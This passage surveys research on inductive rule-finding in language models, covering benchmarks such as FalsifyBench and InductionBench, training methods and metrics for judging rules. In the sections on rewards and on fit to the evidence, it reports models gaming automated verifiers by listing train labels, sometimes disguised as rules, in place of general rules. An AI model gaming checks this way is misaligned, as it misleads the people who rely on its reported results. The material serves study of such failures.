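A player can also find a useful test without trying to refute anything. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a 1989 psychology paper, describes how counterfactual reasoning, or asking what would follow if something were different, can lead to such a test. A player who tries 1, 2, 3 just to see whether the numbers have to be even learns as much as one who set out to disprove the hypothesis.

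### FalsifyBench

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words, partly because language models have very likely read about 2, 4, 6 in training. The categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, where a bird is a kind of vertebrate and a vertebrate is a kind of animal. Each game has a broad hidden category, such as animals, and three starting examples from a narrower category inside it. A player who sees a pocketed bat, a skimmer and *Tarsius glis* (a small primate) will probably think of vertebrates first, so the first hypothesis is too narrow, as in Wason's game.

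The researchers selected 100 of 17,905 possible games, avoiding obscure words. The player has 20 turns. On each turn, it either proposes three items and gives its current hypothesis and reasons, or guesses the rule. The only penalty for a wrong guess is losing the turn.

The same model is both player and judge. As judge, it runs in separate calls with no memory of the game, and decides whether all three items fit the hidden category and whether a guess is right. It also labels each test as positive or negative, based on the player's hypothesis and reasons.

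In one game played by GPT-5.2-Chat, the hidden category was body parts and the examples were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and a third eye. The model first guessed sense organs, which was wrong. It then tested a heart, a kidney and a lung, which are not sense organs. All three fitted the hidden category, so on turn seven the model guessed "anatomical body parts" and won.

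GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games, the best result of the 12 models, and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best among the instruction-tuned models, which answer more directly, with 41%. The others won between 33% and 35%. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-Nano, won only 21% and 12%. Developers have since released stronger models than GPT-5.2-Chat, so 75% probably understates what models could do by the end of 2026.

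Models that made more positive tests tended to win fewer games. The rank correlation over the 12 models was −0.779, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite. Positive tests made up 27.3% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the instruction-tuned models.

### Checking the judge

A player is unlikely to find the rule if the judge gives wrong answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore had a person check the judge's answers to one test and one guess from each of the 1,200 games. Most models judged 85% to 95% of these correctly. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the effects of positive testing and judge errors separately. Going from no positive tests to only positive tests cut the odds of winning to about 1/63, while judge errors made no clear difference. GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5-Nano were broadly similar as judges but won 58%,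 35% and 12% of their games.

The check can miss many errors because it covers only two answers per game. If a judge gets 5% of its answers wrong, about 40% of games with ten answers will contain at least one error, but checking two answers per game will find an error in only about 10% of games. The analysis would then treat many games with errors as error-free and underestimate the effect of errors.

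The labels for positive and negative tests may also be unreliable, since each model labelled its own. In a game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, the player's hypothesis was that the words contain the letter "o", and it tried a chair, a car and a computer. The judge labelled this a negative test, presumably because "chair" and "car" have no "o". But the player then guessed that rule, saying that all three words contained the letter, so it had apparently meant the test as a positive one.

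### How players lose

To see which tests could have worked, the researchers had GPT-5-Mini compare the player's hypothesis with the hidden category at every test. For nearly every model, the hypothesis was too narrow more than half the time, as the design intended. Llama-4-Maverick refuted its current hypothesis with 18.0% of its tests, GPT-5.2-Chat with 49.5% and GPT-OSS-20B with 59.2%.

This rate had a correlation of −0.937 with the share of positive tests. Much of this correlation follows from the design, because only a negative test can refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. GPT-OSS-20B refuted hypotheses more often than GPT-5.2-Chat but won fewer games, so refuting hypotheses was not enough to win.

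A player can also fail despite getting many negative results, as in the game with the letter "o". The hidden category was artefacts, and the examples were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The judge labelled nine of the player's 14 tests as negative. By turn 14 the player had learned that gears, cars and sofas fitted and that rocks, trees and rivers did not. It guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", "non-living things" and "countable nouns", but never man-made objects in general.

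Other lost games followed a similar course. GPT-5.2-Chat's hypotheses partly overlapped the hidden category 27 percentage points more often in the games it lost than in those it won. In 92.0% of its lost games, at least one hypothesis concerned the spelling, sound or form of the words. Bertolazzi and colleagues associate such hypotheses with failure, but the hypotheses may be a result of failure. A lost game lasts all 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat won in 5.6 turns on average, so a lost game leaves more time to try odd ideas after the obvious ones have failed.

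### Choosing tests and using the answers

Two earlier benchmarks help separate a model's choice of tests from its use of the answers. In *WILT*, Banatt, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had models look for 50 hidden rules about three numbers. For each rule, a model could run up to 30 tests before making a single guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model available in 2024, found 14 of the rules. For another ten, its guess captured the main idea but missed a detail, such as whether two of the numbers could be equal. Some models wasted many of their tests. DeepSeek-V2.5 ran about 27 tests per rule, and nearly ten of those were repeats, although the answer to a given test never changes.

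WILT also gives no starting example, which changes what makes a good test. Without one, a model may get "no" for every test, and DeepSeek-V2.5's tests often seem to have been consistent with a rule that allows no set of numbers. A player in that position needs a "yes", so it makes sense to look for one.

Banatt and colleagues then gave models the tests and answers that another model had collected, and asked for the rule straight away. The reasoning model o1-mini found 19 rules from tests that a version of GPT-4o had chosen. When each model played the full game alone, o1-mini had found 13 rules and the GPT-4o version 11. This suggests that o1-mini was better at inferring a rule from evidence, but not at collecting that evidence.

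He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *IDEA*, used tasks in which a model has to find a rule and also act on it. Their benchmark, RULEARN, has 300 puzzles of three kinds:

- In the function puzzles, the player chooses values of *x*, sees what some partly hidden formulas give, and works out the missing coefficients.
- In the escape room, a door opens with a three-digit code. Each digit is the number of watercolours, oils or acrylics of a certain colour, and the colour changes after three failed attempts.
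- In the reactor, the player combines strings of letters under an unknown rule to make a target string. One rule inserts the shorter string into the middle of the longer, so that AB and CDE make CDABE.

IDEA is a method for playing these games. The model states a hypothesis, makes a plan to test or use it, and revises the hypothesis when the results warrant it. The comparison agent also reasons before each action but does not write down a hypothesis or a plan. Both agents had 15 steps.

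| Puzzles solved | Comparison agent | IDEA | Agent that is told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 50.3% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.7% | 29.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.3% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.7% | 4.3% | 5.7% |

He et al. describe the improvement for the first three models as about 10%, but in percentage points it was 7.0, 9.3 and 2.0. The method also reduced repeated actions by 30.2%. It probably helped by making the models more organised, since it prompts them to plan, but not specifically to run tests that could refute the hypothesis.

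Fifty people tried a sample of the puzzles and solved them 63.3% of the time without being told the rule. GPT-4o's first hypothesis was correct about 30% of the time, compared with about 10% for people, who were less willing to commit early. But 40% of people's revisions improved their hypothesis, while fewer than 20% of the models' did. The models often failed to notice that an observation contradicted their hypothesis, and in those cases even a perfect test would not have helped.

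In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of this type, agents design their own probes to learn a rule before they make decisions. In Hero's Journey, by contrast, the accounts of earlier adventurers were fixed in advance.

### Advice that helps people

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods on language models that psychologists have found help people with Wason's game. Each of its 80 games starts with three numbers that fit at least four rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "never increasing". One of the four is the hidden rule. The model alternates between stating its best guess and testing a new set of numbers, for 45 rounds. It gets no feedback on its guesses, and it wins if any of them is right, even if it later switches to another.

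The first piece of advice is to think in opposites. The model picks one feature of the example, tests a set with the opposite feature, and sees whether the answer changes. This is close to the counterfactual reasoning described in 1989. With the second, called Dual-Goal, the model has to find two rules, one for the sets that fit the hidden rule, called "DAX", and one for all other sets, called "MED". The task is logically the same, because a MED set is one that would have received a "no".

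| Average success | No advice | Think in opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with long reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's summary reports an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but this applies only to the models with long reasoning. Without long reasoning, thinking in opposites helped a little, and Dual-Goal lowered success, from 33% to 10% for Qwen3-32B. Some of these models hardly used their tests. Without advice, GPT-4o won nine games, all with its first guess, before it had tested anything.

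Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned models on tests produced under the advice to think in opposites. After this training, Qwen3-32B won 64% of its games without being given the advice, up from 41%. Its success rate rose from 57% to 77% in a different game, where the player works out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller Qwen3-8B showed no clear improvement in that game.

### Does looking for refutation cause success?

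The correlation in FalsifyBench could arise because looking for refutation causes success, or because stronger models are better at winning and also look for refutation more often. Positive tests made up 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it won and 50% in those it lost. Comparing a model with itself in this way removes differences between models but not between games, and the artefact games, which were the hardest, also had the most positive tests. Failure may also lead to positive tests, because a player whose first ideas have failed needs to try out new ones, and a positive test is a natural way to do so.

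Experiments that change how a model chooses its tests are better evidence. Thinking in opposites raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 41% to 61% and its ratio of negative to positive tests from 0.14 to 0.54. But the advice may also have changed other things. With Dual-Goal, Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much per turn, and the extra reasoning might have helped by itself. Longer reasoning cannot explain every gain, since Qwen3-14B wrote hardly any more and its success rate still rose from 34% to 58%. However, thinking in opposites also raised QwQ-32B's success rate from 50% to 59%, even though its ratio of negative to positive tests barely changed.

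Long reasoning had a different effect from the advice. The Qwen3 models can run with or without it, and in all three sizes it brought more success and fewer negative tests:

| | Success without long reasoning | Success with it | Negative tests per positive test without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

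So a model can get better at the game while doing less to refute its hypotheses.

In another experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the models a list of possible rules and told them that all were equally likely. Thinking in opposites roughly doubled the ratio of negative to positive tests for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but Qwen3-14B's success rate stayed at 79% and Qwen3-32B's rose only from 77% to 79%. The researchers suggest that the game had become too easy for the choice of tests to matter much. Another possibility is that negative tests help mainly by leading a model to think of new rules, which it does not need to do when it has a list.

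The fine-tuning gives the strongest support for a causal effect, because Jhaveri and colleagues trained the models only on turns where the models chose a test, not on turns where they stated a rule. But the training text included the reasoning behind each test, so the models may have learned a more general habit of reconsidering. Qwen3-8B also got better at correcting its mistakes in competition mathematics. When it could retry problems it had got wrong, it eventually solved 60% of one problem set, compared with 33% before the fine-tuning.

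Together these experiments suggest that better testing helps, provided the model can detect when an answer contradicts its hypothesis and can generate a better hypothesis. They do not show that models can choose the right kind of test for a situation. Every FalsifyBench game favours negative tests at the start, so a model that used them by default would do well. A matching set of games in which the first hypothesis is usually too broad would favour positive tests instead, and only a model that adapted its tests to the situation would do well on both sets.

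## Whether longer reasoning and training improve induction, 2024 to 2026

In the number games, the Qwen3 models won more often when they wrote out long reasoning first. Other experiments found the opposite. Developers train models to reason at length mostly on mathematics and programming, where correct steps guarantee a correct result, and it isn't obvious that such reasoning should help a model guess a general rule from a few cases.

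### Hidden rules in games

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, showed eight models records of play from altered versions of chess, Texas Hold'em poker, a dice game and blackjack, and asked them to state the rules. Each game combined normal rules with special ones the researchers had invented. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a conference presentation of the same study, lists the special rules. One chess piece moves any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. In poker, a hand of alternating red and black cards counts as a straight.

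Four of the models answer directly (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2), and four are reasoning models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini). GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the true one. Most models got more than 90% of the normal rules right, though they could have partly recalled these rules from training. On the first special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. The reasoning models also did worse on the special rules of the other three games.

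The models compared differed greatly in size. The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini are also small. Size cannot fully explain the results, though, because o3 was OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. The scoring also gave no credit for a rule that fit every move but differed from the intended one. This matters because a chess piece might appear only three times in a record, and several rules can fit three moves.

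### How errors build up

Jin and colleagues explain the drop with a simple mathematical model. At each step, the language model asks itself a question, answers it, and moves its current belief towards the answer. Its distance from the truth then changes like this:

new error = (1 − γα) × old error + γ × noise

Here α, between −1 and 1, measures how relevant the question was, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the belief moves. Suppose γ is 0.5, the error is 10 and there is no noise. A relevant question (α = 1) halves the error to 5, an irrelevant one (α = 0) leaves it at 10, and a misleading one (α = −1) raises it to 15. The next step starts from the resulting error.

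They also derive a best reasoning length, up to which the expected error falls and after which it rises, but this does not follow from the formula alone. If γ and the average quality of the questions stay the same, the expected squared error either only falls or only rises as the reasoning gets longer. It can fall and then rise only if later steps are worse than earlier ones, for instance because the questions become less relevant.

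Two annotators classified the errors of three reasoning models. The ranges cover all three models and all four games:

| Error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Asking the wrong question, such as fixing on an irrelevant feature | 3–14% |
| Using arithmetic where it does not belong, such as treating card suits as numbers | 40–61% |
| Drawing a rule from too few examples | 10–29% |
| Inventing a rule with no support in the examples | 11–26% |
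| Reasoning for too long or not long enough | 1–8% |

The wrong length was therefore the least common problem. Using arithmetic is also more reasonable than it looks, because several of the special rules depend on it. In the dice game, for example, a roll whose total is prime beats everything else.

The researchers tried three fixes: a template (list the relevant objects, propose rules, check them against new cases), worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. With all three combined, accuracy on the first three special rules in chess and dice rose by 20–40%, and the reasoning models overtook the direct ones in most games. The combination did not always beat the best single fix. Part of the gain may come from the extra guidance, since a template and worked examples show a model what to look for. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) reports a similar result on the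 ARC grid puzzles, where adding all the intermediate reasoning to the prompt lowered accuracy but adding carefully selected steps helped.

### InductionBench

Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, avoided the problem of several rules fitting the evidence. Their tasks use functions that rewrite strings of letters, and in the simplest kind, what happens to a letter depends only on that letter and a fixed number of letters just before it. Suppose the alphabet is *a* and *b*, and the function looks at two letters at a time, the current one and the one before. One possible rule is that *a* becomes *b* when it follows a *b*. These are all the inputs of one or two letters:

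| Input | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a | b | aa | ab | bb | bb |

The six pairs show what happens to each letter in every possible situation. Because nothing further back matters, they also determine the output for every longer string, so *baab* must become *bbab*. In the other two kinds of function, the change depends on neighbouring letters of the output, either before or after the current one. If the same rule depended on the previous output letter, *baa* would become *bbb* instead of *bba*, because the second *b* would trigger another change.

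The prompt specifies the kind of function, how many letters the function uses (the window), and the alphabet. Without this information, the six pairs would also fit a function that behaves differently on strings longer than ten letters, much as the emeralds fit "grue".

The number of possible strings grows quickly with the window size. With an alphabet of four letters and a window of four, there are 340 inputs of up to four letters, and the models in the test below received twice that many examples. Each function had three rules. The last column shows how often a model's rules reproduced every example.

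| Model | True rules found | Share of its own rules that were correct | All examples reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.3% | 2.5% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 36.7% | 22.1% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 73.3% | 59.6% | 10% |

The two reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, did far better than the others, but even o3-mini reproduced all the examples for only one function in ten. With five letters and a window of four, it found 37.5% of the rules when there were four rules and 42.0% when there were five. With a window of five, those figures fell to 27.5% and 20.0%, and it never reproduced all the examples. The width of the window therefore mattered more than going from four rules to five. For the other models, when the window was three or four, going from one rule to two or three often brought the last column close to zero.

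New examples beyond the necessary minimum made the models do worse, and repeating the old ones did much less harm. Hua and colleagues conclude that the models' induction is fragile, since more data should clarify the function. But for the simplest kind of function, the minimum set already contains every string up to the width of the window, so any new string is longer and only repeats, in a more complicated form, what the short ones establish. The experiment shows that models are bad at ignoring redundant evidence, which is a different weakness from fragile induction.

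The benchmark's overall scores depend heavily on how the researchers weight the tasks. On a harder set with up to eight letters, o3-mini reproduced all the examples 5.7% of the time when the weights favoured the widest windows, and 33.9% when the weights were more even. These scores date from early 2025, and newer models would probably do much better. Hua and colleagues ask people not to use an existing exact algorithm for these functions, because a model allowed to write and run code could use it to solve the tasks without being good at induction.

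### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that the tasks differ in how far the evidence settles the rule. In InductionBench, a model can go through the possible situations one by one, and each check brings it closer to the only right answer. In the chess games, careful thought can turn up more rules that fit, but three moves are too few to show which is right. A quick first guess may then be as good as a long analysis, or better if the researchers' rule is also the most obvious one.

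The kind of task also matters. *LogiDynamics* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared direct induction with pipelines that form hypotheses and then apply them. The pipelines generally did better, especially on symbolic, visual and harder problems, while direct induction was competitive on text and easier problems. This pattern fits the InductionBench results well but the chess results poorly, since the chess games are symbolic and hard.

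Some tasks also require only an answer, not a rule. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that models continuing a pattern from examples consistently did worse when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly. Its explanation is that models can recognise a pattern without putting it into words, and that writing out their reasoning makes this recognition less effective, while the steps they write are often wrong. This can't explain the results of Jin and colleagues, who asked for the rule itself.

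Their study, InductionBench and FalsifyBench all compared different models, so none of them isolates the effect of reasoning from other differences between models. On FalsifyBench, Bertolazzi and colleagues found reasoning models in both the top two and the bottom two places. The Qwen3 results are better evidence because they compare each model with itself.

### Making induction data by deduction

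A developer can also train a model on induction directly, but this requires examples paired with the right rules. *ItD* (2024), short for Induction through Deduction, produces these pairs using a skill that models already have, which is applying a given rule. For example, given "output the first element of the list", most models can invent a list and work out the answer. ItD has a model guess rules from a task's examples, then write new inputs and outputs for each guess. Even if a guess is wrong for the original examples, it is right for the new ones, provided the model followed it correctly.

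ItD then fine-tunes the model to predict the rule from a single input and output. To use several examples, it combines the separate predictions with a version of Bayes' rule:

P(rule | all *n* examples) ∝ P(rule | example 1) × … × P(rule | example *n*) ÷ P(rule)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

The division corrects for double counting. Each separate prediction already includes the model's general preference for some rules, so multiplying *n* predictions would count that preference *n* times. Suppose the examples are [1, 2] → [1] and [5, 1] → [5]. The first example fits "keep the first number" and "keep the smallest number" equally well, so the model might give each rule a probability of 0.4 (all figures here are invented). Given the second example, it might give "keep the first number" 0.6 and "keep the smallest number" 0.01. If the two rules were equally probable to begin with, "keep the first number"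 is now 60 times as probable as "keep the smallest number".

ItD tested rules by having ChatGPT follow them on new inputs:

| Method | Instruction Induction (Llama 2 7B) | List Functions (Mixtral 8x7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 13.2 | 18.6 |
| Hypothesis refinement, no training | 28.7 | 19.7 |
| Training on the new data, ordinary prompt | 32.5 | 20.1 |
| Full ItD | 38.7 | 21.6 |
| Rules written by people | 67.8 | 37.1 |

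The gain was large on the text tasks of Instruction Induction and small on lists. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on such data, without the special way of combining examples, raised its Instruction Induction score from 56.8 to 62.1, so a stronger model had less to gain. ItD also takes its first guesses from the same tasks it later tests the model on. The results therefore show that a model can prepare itself for a known set of tasks, but not that it gets better at induction in general.

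*MatheMagic* (2025) found no general skill. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 2,500 sets of eight examples for each of several altered rules of arithmetic. The model did well on its training data but largely failed on new data. When training left out one rule, the model could find it only if the rule was exceptionally simple. The results of *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) are a little more encouraging. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B could not continue the sequence 2, 5, 20, 23, 26, 104, 107, 110, 440, 443, but copies trained on either induction or deduction could.

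### Number sequences and executable checks

*Code-Driven Inductive Synthesis* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) argues that induction is hard to teach because the intermediate steps are hard to mark as right or wrong. Its dataset, CodeSeq, avoids this problem by using number sequences from an online encyclopedia. The model writes a program that takes a position and returns the number at that position in the sequence, and a computer checks the program against five to seven terms. When a program fails, a second model explains why and the first tries again. The training data include these corrections so that the trained model learns to test and repair its own rules.

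The later version, by Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Code-driven Number Sequence Calculation*, adds reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. The reward is −1 for an answer in the wrong format and 0 for a program that fails any test. For a program that passes them all, it is

−λ log(*s* + ε) + (1 − λ) × (share of the model's own test cases that were correct)

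where *s* is the share of earlier attempts that solved the problem, λ sets the balance between the two parts, and ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. A problem solved in one attempt out of ten therefore earns more than one solved in four.

| Qwen2.5 7B | New sequences | HumanEval (programming) | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9 | 82.3 | 75.5 | 0.0 |
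| After training | 69.6 | 86.1 | 75.6 | 0.9 |

On sequences, the small model came close to o3-mini (73.2) and Claude Sonnet 4 (75.7). Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 63.4. A simple reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing brought it to 61.9, so the more elaborate reward formula added little. Almost none of the improvement carried over to ARC, where o3-mini scored 34.5. The paper's first version reported that Llama 3 8B gained nearly nine points on MMLU, from 51.8 to 60.6. In the second version, the instruction-tuned Llama started at 62.2 and gained only one point.

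It is also unclear how much induction CodeSeq requires, because the model receives the numbers along with a short story that describes how to calculate them. To check each story, the researchers had another model work out answers from only the story and the positions in the sequence, and kept the problems where its answers matched the actual numbers. A solver can therefore often translate the story into code without finding any pattern in the numbers. That would explain why the training helped more with programming than with ARC. Neither version tested whether the training helps a model generalise from ordinary text.

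### Rewards when several rules are right

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 could continue with 32, if each number is double the last, or with 31, if the numbers count the most pieces a circle can be cut into by joining points on its edge. Both rules fit, so a reward for matching one penalises the other. CodeSeq avoids this problem because the encyclopedia supplies later terms to check a rule against. Rules about carnivorous plants or court judgments usually have no such continuation.

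A model can exploit the obvious alternative, which is to reward any rule that fits the given examples. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a logical rule to predict which ones go east, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, often listed each train's direction instead of giving a general rule. The checking program accepted these lists because every label was correct. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which did not have this kind of training, never produced such lists. A list like this doesn't cover new trains, so a checker could catch it by renaming the trains, which wouldn't affect a rule about red cars.

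*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out mathematically when training can raise the reward while lowering the share of correct answers. It proposes checking some answers more carefully and using the results to correct the direction of training. This reduced cheating in simple decision problems, but it requires a person or system that can recognise a correct rule.

Even with a perfect checker, a reward for single correct answers can lead a model to put most of its probability on one output, and to guess when it is unsure (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026). One remedy is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it with a scoring rule that favours honesty. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time then has an average penalty of 0.40 if it always claims certainty, and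 0.24 if it always says 60%.

The survey by Chen and colleagues suggests inferring the reward from human judgments, but adds that few researchers have combined this approach with reasoning.

### Training on probabilities

Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a probability for each possible answer instead of a single right answer. A language model writes a short scenario in plain English, such as one about athletes who win and lose matches, with questions such as how strong one of them is. It then writes a program that states the scenario's assumptions, such as how much strength varies between players and how much luck affects a match. Answers range from 0 to 100, and running the program gives the probability of each. The researchers made 14,912 scenarios about sport, healthcare and general subjects,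 with about four questions each.

The model is trained to match all of the program's probabilities. If the program assigns a probability of 0.25 to 60, 0.5 to 70 and 0.25 to 80, the loss is lowest when the model does the same. Ordinary training on the average would teach it to answer 70 with complete confidence.

On new sports scenarios, training raised Llama 3 8B's agreement with human judgments from 0.509 to 0.775, where 1 is perfect. Programs of the kind that produced its training data scored 0.769. A model trained only on sport also made smaller errors on healthcare. Gemini 3.1 Pro made larger errors than the untrained Llama, but this comparison favours the trained models because the "true" answers come from the same kind of program. The human judgments are a more independent test.

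The training also made Llama better calibrated on unrelated multiple-choice tests. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Test | Calibration error before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.281 | 0.112 | 60.0% | 61.2% |
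| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.462 | 0.275 | 42.2% | 43.2% |
| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 0.289 | 0.094 | 54.5% | 58.1% |

When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama only on the average answers, its calibration error on MMLU was 0.216, so training on the full probabilities made a real difference. A standard correction that rescales a model's confidence after training did about as well as using the full probabilities (0.100). Combining the two reduced the error to 0.069.

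Of the three methods, this one transfers most clearly to problems in ordinary language, but the model never has to state a rule. It estimates a quantity or picks an option, which is induction only in the broad sense. A model could learn to estimate accurately how likely the next carnivorous plant is to have a trap without getting better at stating the rule.

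## How generated rules are judged valid, 2022 to 2026

Once a model has stated a rule, somebody has to decide whether the rule is any good. Researchers have used several measures for this since 2022, and the verdict depends heavily on which one they choose. DEER's reference rule for the plant passages is "If a plant is carnivorous, then it probably has a trapping structure." Here are four invented candidates, with the score each gets for word overlap:

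| | Candidate rule | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Good | If a plant is carnivorous, then it probably has a trap. | 0.92 |
| False | If an organism is a plant, then it probably has a trapping structure. | 0.89 |
| Narrow | If a plant is a Venus flytrap, then it probably has a trapping structure. | 0.90 |
| Reworded | If a plant eats animals, then it probably grows some device for catching them. | 0.48 |

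The false rule fits all three passages, because each describes a plant with a trap, but most plants have no trap. The narrow rule is true but only repeats the first passage. The reworded rule makes almost the same claim as the reference.

### Word overlap

The scores in the table use METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie introduced in 2005 for machine translation and which Yang and colleagues used for most of their comparisons on DEER. It pairs words in the candidate with words in the reference. Two words match if they are identical, share a stem (like "trap" and "trapping") or appear as synonyms in a dictionary database. In its standard form, the score is

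METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × [1 − 0.5 × (runs / matches)³]

P is the share of the candidate's words that have a match, R is the share of the reference's words that do, and a run is an unbroken stretch of matching words in the same order. The formula gives R much more weight than P. The false rule has 13 words, the reference has 12, and 11 words match, so the first part of the formula comes to 0.91. The matches form four runs because "is" comes before "a plant" instead of after it, which lowers the score to 0.89.

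METEOR therefore gives the false rule and the good one almost the same score, and the reworded rule a far lower one. Even the 0.48 is inflated, because DEER gives systems the template to fill in, so stock words such as "if" and "then" match automatically. The same claim written as "Plants that eat animals usually grow some device for catching them" would score 0.04.

To compare METEOR with human ratings, Yang and colleagues scaled each of the first author's four labels for each rule in DEERLET to run from 0 to 1, then multiplied the four. METEOR had a correlation of 0.29 with the result, and BLEU, the other common measure of word overlap, had 0.24. They call 0.29 relatively high because such correlations typically reach only 0.14 to 0.19 in research on dialogue, but METEOR still accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ratings (0.29² ≈ 0.08). An average over hundreds of rules is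 more reliable than a single score because random errors cancel out, but a system that consistently words its rules differently from the references would still lose points every time.

METEOR also counts only the rules that a system keeps after filtering, so a very cautious system could raise its average by keeping just its safest rule. Yang and colleagues added a second measure, weighted recall or WRecall, to balance this. It sorts all the generated rules by their METEOR scores and divides them into ten equal blocks. The best block has a weight of 45, the next 35, and so on down to −45. The recall of a block is the share of its rules that the filters keep, and

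WRecall = (Σ weight × recall + 125) / 250

The positive weights add up to 125 and the negative ones to −125. A system without filters keeps every block whole, so the weights cancel and it always scores 125/250 = 0.5, regardless of the quality of its rules. A filter that discarded everything or kept the same share of every block would also score 0.5. WRecall thus measures how well the filters separate good rules from bad ones, unlike ordinary recall, which measures how many of the good ones are kept.

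The measure also relies on METEOR to identify the good rules. In a version scaled down to the four plant rules, the good, narrow, false and reworded rules would get weights of 15, 5, −5 and −15, following METEOR's ranking. A perfect filter would keep the good and reworded rules and score (15 − 15 + 20)/40 = 0.5, the same as no filter, while a filter that kept the good and narrow rules would score 1.

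GREEN combines the two measures as √(METEOR × WRecall), with METEOR on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-J without filters scored √(25.28 × 0.50) = 3.56, and the fine-tuned filters raised this to 4.11. But the same filters slightly lowered F1, which also combines precision with recall, from 0.62 to 0.61 based on the first author's labels. Yang and colleagues prefer human evaluation and recommend the automatic scores for quick preliminary checks.

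### Fit to the evidence

A measure that doesn't use the reference avoids the problem of wording. In their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues propose *observation coverage*, the share of the given observations that agree with the rule. If the rule is a program, a computer runs it on each observation separately. If it is in English, a model judge can check it against them. A rule that agrees with three observations out of five scores 0.6, while an all-or-nothing measure would give it zero. The checks also show which observations the rule gets wrong, which helps in revising it.

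On the plant passages, the good and reworded rules both score 3 out of 3, as they should, but so does the false rule. The narrow rule doesn't apply to pitcher plants or sundews, so it could score 3 or 1, depending on how the tester treats cases a rule doesn't cover. Such cases seldom arise with number lists, where a rule normally applies to every input, but most rules in ordinary language have a condition that some observations don't meet.

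A rule that only lists the observations does just as well. "Venus flytraps, pitcher plants and sundews have trapping structures" agrees with all three passages and covers no other plant. Chen and colleagues warn elsewhere in the survey that language models often find accidental patterns that fit only the observations, but measuring coverage cannot reveal these patterns.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* found that models exploit this gap in puzzles about trains. The table shows results on the 250 hardest tasks. A model passed by listing if its answer labeled every train correctly but failed after the researchers renamed the trains and their cars.

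| Model | Solved with a general rule | Passed by listing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% |

Judged by coverage alone, GPT-5 nano would have solved 77% of these tasks, well ahead of GPT-5. Some lists were also hard to recognise because they looked like rules. In one, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has one particular car, or another particular car, and so on. Each of those cars belongs to a single train, so the answer only lists individual trains.

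Training a model on the measure can even create the behaviour. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, rewarding one for correct labels and the other only for rules that still worked after the renaming. About halfway through 500 steps of training, the first copy began to earn reward with answers that failed after renaming, while the second never did.

Renaming is a good test for lists, but it doesn't detect the false plant rule, which mentions no names. It can also be hard to tell which words in prose are mere names. "Train 7" refers to one object, while "Venus flytrap" refers to a species, so even the narrow rule covers individual plants that nobody has seen.

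### Accuracy on new cases

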